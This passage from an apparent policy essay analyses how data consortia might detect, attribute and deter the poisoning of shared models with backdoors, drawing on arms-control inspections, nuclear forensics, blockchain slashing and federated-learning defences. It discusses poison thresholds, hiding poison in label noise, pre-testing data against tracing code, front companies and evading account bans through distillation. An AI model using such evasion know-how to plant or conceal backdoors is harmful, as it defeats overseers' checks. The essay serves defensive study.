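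Either result weakens evidence based on style, because a familiar style may be imitated if agents imitate well, and style can't separate suspects if all agents behave alike. The experiments used only one attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, and unlike several of the real groups, the agents did not write custom malware, encrypt their control channels or erase their tracks. Investigators could still use such features to tell a real group from an imitation, at least until agents learn to copy them.

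The experiments also support deterrence by denial. On the second network, which had stronger internal barriers, the defenders held off or contained nearly every attack, whichever group the agent was imitating. Quick detection mattered less. In one case the defender noticed the intruder after eight minutes and still lost every machine.

Like UTrace's rankings, a backdoor's resemblance to one member's work can guide a consortium committee's investigation but cannot justify a penalty. The trigger might resemble that member's record format, or the method might resemble one its engineers once published, but an AI agent could copy either feature.

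### How a consortium's position differs

A consortium starts with a short list of suspects, which makes ordinary evidence much more useful. Suppose a clue is ten times as likely to point to a particular suspect if that suspect is guilty as if someone else is. With nine equally likely suspects, the chance that it points to the culprit is 10 ÷ (10 + 8), or 56%. With 200, it is about 5%. A second, independent clue of the same strength against the same suspect raises the chance to 93% with nine suspects, but only to 33% with 200.

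The calculation assumes that the culprit is on the list. An outsider who broke into a member's systems would not be on it, and the evidence might then strongly implicate the wrong organisation.

Signed submissions give the consortium another advantage, because a signature is harder to fake than the servers, code and habits from which investigators infer the source of a cyberattack. The committee would still have to find out whether the member knew about the poison, without an intelligence agency to intercept messages or watch buildings. The contract can partly make up for this by requiring members to keep access logs and let an outside investigator examine them.

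The contract also lets a consortium penalize a member without relying on diplomacy, because the consortium can hold each member's bond from the start. The United States needed more than a year of pressure to get a promise from China.

The consortium's main disadvantage is that it may discover the harm late. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by their own people. European researchers uncovered it because it had spread to computers around the world. A backdoor in a private model would not spread this way, so outsiders would have little chance of finding it.

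The poisoner may have left and recovered its bond before the members notice the poisoning. If the consortium returns each bond a year after the model's release but needs 18 months to discover a backdoor, the poisoner forfeits nothing, however accurate the trace. Keeping the bonds and the tracing records for as long as anyone uses the model would prevent this, but it would tie up members' money for years.

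## The record of inspection and attribution in arms control

States that violate arms control treaties are a closer match for consortium members than hackers are, because these states have accepted rules and often inspections, while hackers have promised their victims nothing.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what would happen next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters only violators who fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Even near-certain detection will not deter a state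 that thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response. A bank caught poisoning a fraud detector could likewise threaten to sue, leave before the others can claim its bond, or pay the penalty.

Iklé considered four kinds of response and found a weakness in each.

| Response | Weakness | Counterpart in a consortium |
|---|---|---|
| World opinion | People forget quickly | Damage to reputation |
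| Political and economic sanctions | Adventurous violators fear them less than cautious ones do, and the injured state may have other plans to protect | Suspension or expulsion |
| Military measures that restore the earlier balance | The violator ends up no worse off than if it had complied | Removing the poison and retraining the model |
| Measures that go beyond restoring the balance | The injured state must spend more on defence and risk an arms race | Taking the bond and suing for damages |

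A consortium's natural response is to restore the balance by repairing the model, because its members want one that works. But Iklé summed up the cheat's view of this response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the running example, a 60% chance of timely repair still leaves the poisoner with an expected gain of €0.8 million. To deter the poisoner, members must show that they are willing to punish it despite drawbacks such as legal fees and the loss of its data.

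Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more tools for enforcing treaties but had seldom brought a violator back into compliance without regime change. One obstacle was that a violation rarely threatens everyone. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Similarly, if one bank in a consortium of nine aimed an error at another, the other seven would have little reason to give up a useful partner.

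Another obstacle was disagreement about evidence. In the 1980s the United States failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that some governments must find it easier to argue about the evidence than to act on it. Consortium members who cannot see the poisoned records would have the same excuse for not acting.

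### How nuclear safeguards define success

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its official objective includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) recounts how an advisory group quantified this objective in 1977 to guide inspection planning. The table gives the figures from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

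| Goal | Official figure | Counterpart for poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity: the amount from which someone might make a bomb | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The number of poisoned examples that might plant a backdoor: more than 100 and at most 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' tests |
| Time limit for detection | One month for material ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is in irradiated fuel, one year if it needs further enrichment or conversion in a reactor | The time between the submission of the data and the release of the model |
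| Detection probability | 90% ("high") or 20% ("low") | The chance that a check finds this much poison in a contribution |
| False alarm probability | Usually 5% or less | The chance that a check flags a clean contribution |

The IAEA kept the same quantities in the 2022 edition, but it now also tailors its performance targets to each state.

Inspectors use the detection probability to decide how much to sample. Suppose a contribution contains 250 poisoned records and a check inside the TEE recognises every poisoned record it examines. A random sample of 0.92% of the records then has a 90% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 0.09% has a 20% chance. If the check recognises only one poisoned record in ten, a 90% chance of detection requires a 9.2% sample. The last figure assumes the check's misses are independent. But poisoned records built by the same method resemble each other,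 so a check that misses one may miss them all, however large the sample.

A 5% false alarm rate would be too high for imposing penalties. With nine honest members, there would be a 37% chance of at least one false alarm per training cycle. The IAEA investigates an alarm before drawing conclusions, and a consortium would have to do the same. To keep each honest member's chance of wrongful punishment at the running example's 1%, the investigation would have to clear at least 80% of wrongly flagged members.

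Cochran thinks the official quantities are about eight times too high and the time limits poorly chosen. A state with everything else prepared could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, well within the one-month limit. Even a month would be too short for diplomats to stop it. A consortium has an advantage because it can delay the model's release until the checks are complete.

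Measurement error is harder to avoid. Cochran considers a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel contains about 800 kg of plutonium, and the plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5% to 1%, or 4 to 8 kg. A state could therefore hide the theft of up to one significant quantity a year within the ordinary error, and at a plant ten times larger it could do so in about a month. Labelling errors could hide poison in the same way. If 1% of a bank's 50,000 records carry wrong labels by accident, another 250 wrong labels would not stand out.

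Inspectors who find a violation cannot punish it themselves. The IAEA reports suspected non-compliance to its governing board, which informs the member states and the United Nations. Those states then decide how to respond, which is the question Iklé raised.

### The INF missile treaty: detection without compliance

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001.

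In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it. The United States did not publicly give the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, when it also restricted exports to companies that helped make the missile. Russia later said that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of its own violations. NATO endorsed the American finding in December 2018. The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 with the missile still in service.

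The National Institute for Public Policy (2018) lists questions to ask about any violation, including whether the violator expected no response or a penalty it could accept. Russia's expectations are not public, but the penalty was light. The end of the treaty allowed the United States to build the same kind of missile, which at most restored the balance in Iklé's sense. It also freed Russia from a treaty its leaders had complained about for years.

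A consortium could face the same problem with a member that wants the project to fail. Expulsion or the collapse of the consortium would do little harm to that member, though forfeiting a bond still would. But the INF case is a poor guide to how often detection deters, because a violation deterred by fear of detection would leave no dispute to study.

### Chemical attacks in Syria: attribution without agreement

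In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and gave up its declared stockpile. Chemical attacks continued, and the power to assign blame for them changed hands several times, which makes Syria a rough test of whether attribution deters.

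| Period | International body that could assign blame | Attacks attributed to the government |
|---|---|---|
| To August 2015 | None; investigators could only confirm that an attack had happened | Several with chlorine, including Talmenes and Sarmin |
| August 2015 to November 2017 | A joint UN–OPCW team | Sarin at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in spring 2017 |
| November 2017 to June 2018 | None, after Russia vetoed the team's renewal | Chlorine at Saraqib and Douma |
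| June 2018 to the fall of the government in December 2024 | The OPCW | A US allegation of one chlorine attack, in May 2019 |

The second period is the best evidence that attribution alone did not deter further attacks. In August and October 2016 the joint team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks. Within six months the Syrian air force was using sarin, which killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

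Something does seem to have restrained the government in the last period, when it fought a major offensive in Idlib in 2019 and 2020 without any confirmed use of chemical weapons. But the OPCW's new power may not have been the reason. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian chemical sites in April 2018, and the government had since recaptured most of the rebel areas near Damascus.

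The air strikes came before international investigators had assigned blame. The United States attacked a Syrian air base three days after Khan Shaykhun, and the three countries struck a week after Douma, acting on their own intelligence. International investigators did not blame the government for Khan Shaykhun until October 2017, or for Douma until January 2023. The main penalty that followed the OPCW's own findings was the loss of Syria's voting rights in the organisation in 2021.

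If a consortium's members must vote to begin or extend an investigation, an ally of the accused may be able to block it, as Russia did with its veto. The contract could instead appoint the investigator and fix its powers before anyone is under suspicion.

### Iraq: inspections evaded, then apparently effective

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and missed a secret weapons programme, even though prototype facilities stood at a site its inspectors visited. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* reports that in the month before the postwar inspections began, Iraq removed much of the most incriminating equipment and invented explanations for the rest. Inspectors collected dust from surfaces, and laboratory analysis of the dust helped disprove those explanations.

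Iraq had time to prepare but could not remove traces it did not know it had left. A poisoner that can run the consortium's tracing code in advance is better placed, because it can adjust its data until the code finds nothing. The theory of inspection games suggests that some unannounced tests would help.

Iraq also hid its biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. In 2001 Roberts still counted Iraq among the cases where nearly a decade of effort had failed to restore compliance. But after the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

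Inspections probably deterred Iraq from rebuilding its arsenal, although sanctions and bombing make it impossible to credit inspections alone. Iraq wanted the sanctions lifted, and being caught rebuilding would have made that less likely. But Iraq had destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Its earlier lies and continued obstruction made its denials hard to believe, and it was invaded over weapons it no longer had.

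An honest contributor that deletes its data after training could likewise lack the records that might clear it of a false accusation. Keeping an encrypted copy along with the signed digest would protect honest members and help convict guilty ones.

### Nuclear forensics and attacks by proxy

A hostile state could poison a model through a company that appears independent. The closest case in arms control is a state that secretly gives terrorists a nuclear weapon. After an explosion, forensic scientists would collect debris, measure its composition and compare the results with records of known nuclear material. Michael Levi argued in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Issues in Science and Technology) that if the United States could trace a weapon this way, it could credibly threaten the supplier. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence*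 (2021) still treats forensics as an important part of deterrence, but warns that the American programme lacks resources in most areas.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that the threat of retaliation is already credible without better forensics. A leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly, so using terrorists makes sense only if the sponsor is likely to stay anonymous. To stay anonymous, the sponsor would have to prevent investigators from linking the attack to the terrorists or the terrorists to the sponsor.

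Lieber and Press used a decade of data on conventional terrorism to study how often attacks are traced to the terrorists responsible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives their attribution rates for the smallest and largest attacks.

| Attacks | Share attributed to a group |
|---|---|
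| Up to four deaths | 40% |
| About 100 deaths or more | 73% |
| Ten or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The last row covers only 37 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The data also show whether somebody named a group, but not whether the name was right. Some groups claim attacks themselves, which a poisoner is unlikely to do. The 40% rate for small attacks may be a better guide to poisoning than the 97%, because a backdoor that causes modest losses would not set off a national manhunt.

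Lieber and Press have no comparable data on the link between terrorists and their sponsors, so they reason that a sponsor would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a capable group it had worked with for years. Few groups have several sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with enough nuclear material for a bomb. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, their Belfer Center policy brief, adds that governments usually solve such cases with phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies.

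A state would also want a trusted company as its proxy in a consortium, and a history of contracts or shared staff might reveal the connection. But many companies have ties to several governments, and poisoning data requires no rare material. The signature on the data would identify the company but not a sponsor.

### Replies to Lieber and Press

Several critics argue that terrorists could obtain weapons without a government deciding to supply them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft of nuclear material more likely than a deliberate handover. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds the argument persuasive overall but notes that the supplier could be an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

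A guilty government could use the same possibility as an excuse and blame a rogue officer. Press answered this objection in the comments on *The Sham of All Fears*, a blog summary of Lieber and Press (2013), arguing that no leader would gamble the country's survival on the mercy of enemies who had traced the bomb to it. This reply depends on the victim's willingness to retaliate despite some doubt. A court is more cautious, so a company that blames a hacker or a rogue employee has a much better chance of escaping punishment. A contract could reduce that chance by making each member liable for whatever it signs, regardless of who planted the poison.

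Baxter (2015), in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics*, argues that nuclear forensics is too slow. A reliable result would take 21 to 90 days at best. In Baxter's data on 263 major terrorist attacks between 1990 and 2004, governments retaliated after a median of 12 days. Attackers were known in 85% of conventional attacks but only 37% (20 of 54) of attacks that Baxter classes as chemical, biological or radiological, and governments retaliated in every case.

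The 37% figure deserves little weight, because 54 such attacks on this scale are far more than the few that are widely known. The objection about speed applies to forensics, not to the ordinary intelligence that Lieber and Press emphasise. A consortium can avoid the problem by withdrawing the model at once and deciding on penalties later.

Forensic evidence also has gaps. According to MIT Technology Review, American intelligence agencies ruled out the other known sources of a batch of uranium and concluded that North Korea had supplied it. A consortium has a complete list of contributors, so it could try the same method, but it would need a reliable way to clear each innocent contributor. Global Security Review describes uranium that a smuggler tried to sell in Moldova in 2011. Analysts traced it to Russia with high confidence, but the United States would find it hard to hold another major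 nuclear power responsible for lax security. A consortium would likewise find it hard to punish a member whose data it could not replace.

Earlier studies were more doubtful about deterrence than Lieber and Press. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) calls the prospects for deterrence uncertain and advises policymakers to allow for that uncertainty. *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence*, based on a student thesis from 2005–06, concludes that attribution then had little deterrent value, but that more publicity and an international review of the evidence could increase it. No state is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon, but this could be either because deterrence worked or because no state wanted to.

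### What inspectors may look at

Arms control depends on seeing at least part of what a treaty limits. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite was due overhead, so the other side could check that the missiles were still there. Members of a confidential data consortium, by contrast, have agreed not to look at each other's data. Software can examine the records for them, but it can find only what its designers thought to look for.

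The superpowers also agreed to forgo some inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* explains that Cold War negotiators assigned each missile or bomber a default number of warheads, based on the most it could carry, instead of asking to count the warheads inside. A consortium could similarly assume that every contribution is wholly poisoned and cap its size so that it could do little harm. But the cap would have to be lower than the few hundred examples that can plant a backdoor, and each drug company supplied far more than that for OpenFold3.

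Nuclear inspectors can also look for a shortage, since careful accounts can reveal that plutonium has been diverted even if nobody finds it. Poisoning adds something to a dataset and need not leave anything missing. The nearest equivalent check is to compare two member banks' records of the same payment. Most other data, including a hospital's scans and a drug company's protein structures, have no second copy to check against.

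## State-backed, anonymous and insolvent contributors

The €10 million sanction in the running example deters a contributor that can pay it, cannot change its name, controls its own data and bears its own losses. If any of these conditions is missing, even a perfect trace may do little to deter poisoning.

### Four ways to escape the sanction

In the table, as in the running example, the gain is €2 million and p − f is 0.20. The last column is the gain minus 0.20 times the poisoner's actual loss.

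| Poisoner | Real cost of a €10 million sanction | Expected advantage of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | €10m | €0 |
| A state repays 80% of the sanction | €2m | €1.6m |
| A state values the backdoor at €100 million | €10m | €98m |
| Returns under a new name for €0.55 million and has posted no bond | €0.55m | €1.89m |
| Owns only €3 million | €3m | €1.4m |
| Hacker working through an honest member | €0 | €2m |

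If a state reimburses 80% of a contributor's sanction, the consortium must charge €50 million to inflict a real loss of €10 million. If the state reimburses all of it, no sanction works. A state may also want the backdoor for reasons unrelated to a company's profits, such as watching a rival country's payments. If the backdoor is worth €100 million to the state, the smallest deterrent sanction is €500 million. Honest members in this example leave once the sanction passes €50 million, so the contract cannot deter anyone whose gain exceeds €10 million.

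Insolvency has the best-developed theory. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Such parties treat any liability above their assets as if it equalled their assets, so they take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. To deter the company with €3 million, the consortium would need a p − f of two-thirds. With a 70% chance of enforcement, it would have to notice and correctly trace about 97% of attacks. Companies can also arrange their own insolvency. A parent can join through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, and the subsidiary can pay out its gains before an investigation ends.

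If an intruder poisons an honest member's data, a correct trace leads to the member and the intruder loses nothing. Making the member pay still gives it a reason to guard its records, though perhaps a weak one. Suppose that intruders have a 2% chance each year of planting a backdoor through this member, and that better security would halve the risk. The member would save €21,000 a year in expected sanctions (0.01 × 0.21 × €10 million), so it would spend no more than that on the improvement. (Like other mistakes about identity, this risk does not belong in f, but it does make membership less attractive.)

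A contract could instead excuse any hacked member that had met an agreed security standard. Meeting the standard would save the member the whole €42,000 that it expects to lose with weak security. Shavell found that this kind of negligence rule preserves incentives better than strict liability when assets are limited, because enough care removes the liability. But a member could meet the standard, poison the model and blame an intruder.

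### When a new name costs nothing

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied contributors who return under another name. In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but any player can drop their name and return as a newcomer. If established players treated newcomers as well as they treated each other, a cheater could start again without penalty.

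Established players therefore take advantage of newcomers until the newcomers have built up a record of cooperation. This happens to honest newcomers even if nobody ever cheats, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better while names are free. One solution is to charge for names, but this may exclude people who cannot afford the fee. Another is for a trusted issuer to give each person a single identifier that they cannot replace. Cryptography can prevent even the issuer from knowing which identifier belongs to whom.

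In a consortium, dues might be a waiting period in which a newcomer supplies data but doesn't receive the model. The €0.55 million in the table assumes €50,000 to set up a company and one year without a model worth €0.5 million a year. To deter poisoning without any other penalty, the dues would have to reach €10 million, or 20 years of waiting. They are practical only with early detection. If the members catch 90% of attacks before the poisoner gains anything, the dues need to be only €0.66 million, or about 16 months of waiting.

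### Bans against replaceable accounts

A 2026 dispute over copied AI models tested bans on a large scale. The models were copied by distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but some American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way. Distillation is not poisoning, since the copier takes answers and supplies no data, but the case is relevant because the usual sanction was the loss of an account, and accounts were easy to replace.

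In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so losing one account made little difference. Resellers supplied the accounts and replaced those that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

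Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, so by its account identification was not the weak point.

The accusations continued after Anthropic had named the companies. In an April memo, the White House said that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to avoid detection (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A congressional report that month found that Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls (summarised in ASIS International, *Distillation AI Systems*). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot again, this time of copying Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

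In September three American security agencies named six companies, including the three from February. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that when a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Some independent researchers also doubted the July accusation, complaining that the US government had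 shown no evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

If the accusations are right, neither bans nor public naming stopped the copying, though nobody knows how much more would have occurred without them. A consortium of nine banks is less exposed, because a new member must persuade the others to admit it and must sign a contract. The comparison better fits open networks, where anyone can earn money by contributing to a model.

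### Identity checks and sponsors

Anthropic responded partly by tightening checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Resellers can defeat such checks by having someone other than the account's user pass them. The equivalent in a consortium is a front company with respectable directors. The members would need to know who owns an applicant, who pays it and where its data came from. They can learn some of this from a bank's licence, which takes years to replace, whereas a data supplier may be a few months old.

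Checks on hardware are weaker because one owner can buy a hundred devices. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes that every contributor to an open network post a deposit and prove that it uses a genuine device. The design pays for what an update adds to the model, so that splitting the update among a hundred names earns nothing extra. That removes the motive to use many names for reward fraud, but a poisoner may still want them to get around a limit on each name.

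A sponsor can make up for a newcomer's lack of assets. Suppose a newcomer has €1 million and an established company guarantees the other €9 million of the sanction. If the sponsor sees a 2% chance that the newcomer will poison the model, it expects to lose about €126,000, with about €38,000 coming from deserved sanctions and €88,000 from wrongful ones. Honest newcomers would therefore pay a sponsorship fee that, if fairly priced, mostly covers the tracing tool's mistakes.

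The newcomer still risks only its €1 million, plus whatever the sponsor can recover from it. The guarantee helps mainly by giving a sponsor with money a reason to investigate the newcomer first. A sponsor that isn't a competitor might be allowed to look at the records. But a state that can create a front company may also be able to provide a sponsor for it.

### Bonds and the record of confiscation

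Requiring contributors to post a bond solves the problem of insolvency, because the consortium already holds the money. It also makes each new identity expensive. A bond does not deter a hacker who poisons a contributor's data, because the contributor loses the deposit, and it barely deters a state with a large budget.

Honest members also bear the cost of the bond. If a company could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, a €10 million bond costs it €500,000 a year, which is the full value of membership in the running example. A €0.66 million bond, which is enough when members catch 90% of attacks in time, costs €33,000 a year.

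Proof-of-stake blockchains have the longest record of automatic confiscation. On Ethereum, the largest of them, operators deposit currency to run validators, which confirm transactions. If a validator signs two contradictory messages, anyone can submit both signatures as proof. The software then takes part of the deposit and expels the validator, a penalty called slashing. Between December 2020 and September 2025, Ethereum slashed roughly 500 validators out of more than 1.2 million, or about 0.04%.

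Many of these cases were accidents. A typical mistake is to run the same validator on two machines at once. The blockchain records the contradictory signatures but not the reason for them, so nobody can count the mistakes exactly. Four incidents that operators or their partners attributed to technical faults account for about 145 validators: 75 run by Staked in 2021, 11 by RockLogic and 20 by Launchnodes in 2023, and 39 linked to Ankr in 2025.

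The low total could mean that the threat works, or that few operators had anything to gain. At least one deliberate violation was very profitable. In April 2023, a validator whose whole deposit was worth less than $60,000 broke the signing rule as part of a scheme that, according to US prosecutors, took about $25 million from other traders.

Ethereum limits careless operators' losses by taking little of a validator's deposit when it breaks the rules alone, and more when many do so at around the same time. If a third of all deposits are involved, those validators can lose their entire deposits. A consortium cannot copy this sliding scale because its main threat is a single poisoner, who would lose little.

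### What a program can prove about a contributor

Slashing works without a court because two contradictory signatures prove the fault by themselves. Several recent proposals add deposits or automatic payments to federated learning, and the faults they can prove this way are mostly in the computation.

*DICE* (Lin, Xie et al., 2026) proposes a system in which data holders train parts of a model and validators check the results. Only the validators post deposits. Honest validators that run the same check on the same input get identical answers, so a committee can identify one that reports something else. A data holder's update must score above a threshold on a set of validation examples, so a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact would pass. If an update fails, the data holder loses its reward but no deposit.

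Onobhayedo and Oamen propose asking contributors for deposits, but the cryptographic receipts in their design would prove faults other than poisoning, such as a server combining the updates wrongly or an operator changing the rules afterwards. Nobody has yet built the design.

*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lets contributors challenge a server that publishes the wrong rewards. The system handled 800 participants, and settling 50 rounds of training cost about $4. It does not check the server's judgement of each contribution, so if the server mistakes poison for good data, the system still pays the poisoner.

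Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, avoid the need for a trusted test set by rewarding contributors for agreeing with each other. In one version, each contributor reports whether each parameter should go up or down. A contributor earns a point when its answer matches a randomly chosen peer's answer for the same parameter, and loses one when its answer for one parameter matches the peer's answer for another, so giving the same answer everywhere earns nothing. In a test with one contributor that reversed its answers, the attacker received full payment under an older rule and less under the new one.

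The guarantee requires an honest majority. The penalty grows with the amount of disagreement, not with the damage, so a poisoner that reversed 1% of its answers would lose only about 2% of its expected pay. Low pay is also not evidence of guilt, because an honest contributor with poor data would disagree with its peers too.

A consortium could use such programs to confiscate a bond for a forged signature, a missing record or a refusal to cooperate with an audit. A person or committee would still have to weigh the evidence of poisoned data.

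### Staged admission

Staged admission limits what a newcomer can do before the other members know it well. A consortium might accept only a few records at first, test models trained with and without them, and raise the limit after each cycle in which the tests find no problem. The waiting period acts as the dues Friedman and Resnick describe, and it also produces evidence about the newcomer.

The limit has to apply to a contributor's total records across all deliveries. If 250 poisoned records are enough for a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' tests, a newcomer allowed to add 100 per cycle passes that number in the third cycle, provided the consortium keeps training on the earlier records. Five newcomers under common control, each limited to 50 records, can together supply 250 in the first cycle.

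Staged admission works best against a poisoner that needs money soon. It is less effective against a state, which can supply good data for years and poison the model only once it has full rights. The delay may also drive an honest start-up out of business.

### What still deters a state

A state may care about losing access to the model, but a defender that already withholds access has little left to withdraw. Anthropic was in this position in the copying dispute because it already refused to sell access to Claude in China. Restrictions can even increase the gain from the next offence. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes distillation partly as a way to compensate for American limits on advanced chips. When the report appeared in November 2026, distillation had spread from academic experiments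 into mainstream industry, and the United States had just announced tighter chip limits.

Exposing a front company may be a stronger deterrent. The company may have taken years to build, and investigators who expose it may find others that share its owners, staff or bank accounts. Exposure also doesn't require a court. In the running example, its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, compared with 0.21 for a sanction. A front worth €30 million to its sponsor would therefore be worth risking only for a gain of more than €9 million. This assumes that members publish their findings, which they may be reluctant to do. The state can also avoid the risk by hacking an honest member instead of using its own front.

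A consortium cannot control whether one government retaliates against another. The retaliating government would first have to accept the finding, and few governments would treat a faulty fraud detector as urgently as an explosion traced to a supplier through nuclear forensics. The government would then have to connect the company to the state. After nearly two years of alleged copying, the American agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying that the government ordered them.

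Retaliation also invites a response. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's American source. Two months later, China publicly threatened countermeasures. An accusation might lead to a bargain if a government backs it with a costly threat, as with the indictments of Chinese officers, but a consortium cannot promise that any government will do so.

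### Making the attack fail

Denial works against any attacker, but it discourages an attempt only if the attempt costs something. If an attack costs C, succeeds with probability m and is worth B to the attacker when it succeeds, it is unprofitable when m × B is less than C. A state that must spend €5 million on a front to plant a backdoor worth €100 million is deterred only if its chance of success is below 5%. For a hacker who spends €50,000 on a backdoor worth €2 million, the threshold is 2.5%. Attackers who are not deterred will still succeed less often.

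All the main methods disadvantage honest members with unusual data. One method caps each member's influence. Suppose nine banks each propose a change to one of a model's parameters. Eight propose 1. The ninth, the only one that handles a certain kind of foreign transfer, honestly proposes 5. The average is 1.44, but the median is 1, so a consortium that uses the median ignores the ninth bank as it would a poisoner. The shared model may then miss fraud in those transfers. Such caps can even backfire. Onobhayedo and Oamen cite research in which plain averaging did better than more defensive rules when attackers had poisoned labels and members' data differed.

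Lin and colleagues restrict influence differently. A contributor whose computer cannot hold the whole model changes only a slice of it and the output layer, and the update must still pass the validation test. The pass mark rises as the model improves. A contributor whose records help only with cases missing from the validation set could fail repeatedly and earn nothing.

Seddik and colleagues propose a second method, which is to let honest training wear the backdoor away. The model's owner picks one trainer at random for each step, and the backdoor works only after a certain number of malicious steps. Suppose five are enough and one trainer in nine is malicious. The backdoor then takes 45 steps on average if honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, but about 66,000 if each honest step erases that progress. The strength of the defence therefore depends heavily on how much of the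 attacker's progress honest steps undo.

The attacker must also not know when training will end, or it could poison the last few steps and leave no time for recovery. A consortium could let the code inside the TEE choose the end at random. A bigger difficulty is that a consortium that shuffles everyone's records together trains on the poison again in every pass, whereas the trainers in this design all work from the same data, so most steps are free of poison. The consortium could finish with a round of training on trusted records alone, but this would probably also weaken what the model had learned from rare, honest records.

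The third method is to screen the data. Suppose a screen discards the most unusual 1% of all records, and one bank supplies 5% of the records but half of those discarded. That bank loses 10% of its data, while the others lose about 0.5% of theirs. A poisoner, meanwhile, can make its records look ordinary. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

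Secrecy can make false alarms more harmful. The American advisory suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. As The Next Web points out, an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know. Similarly, a consortium that secretly gave less weight to a suspect's data would avoid a dispute, but an honest member could not appeal because it would not know about the decision.

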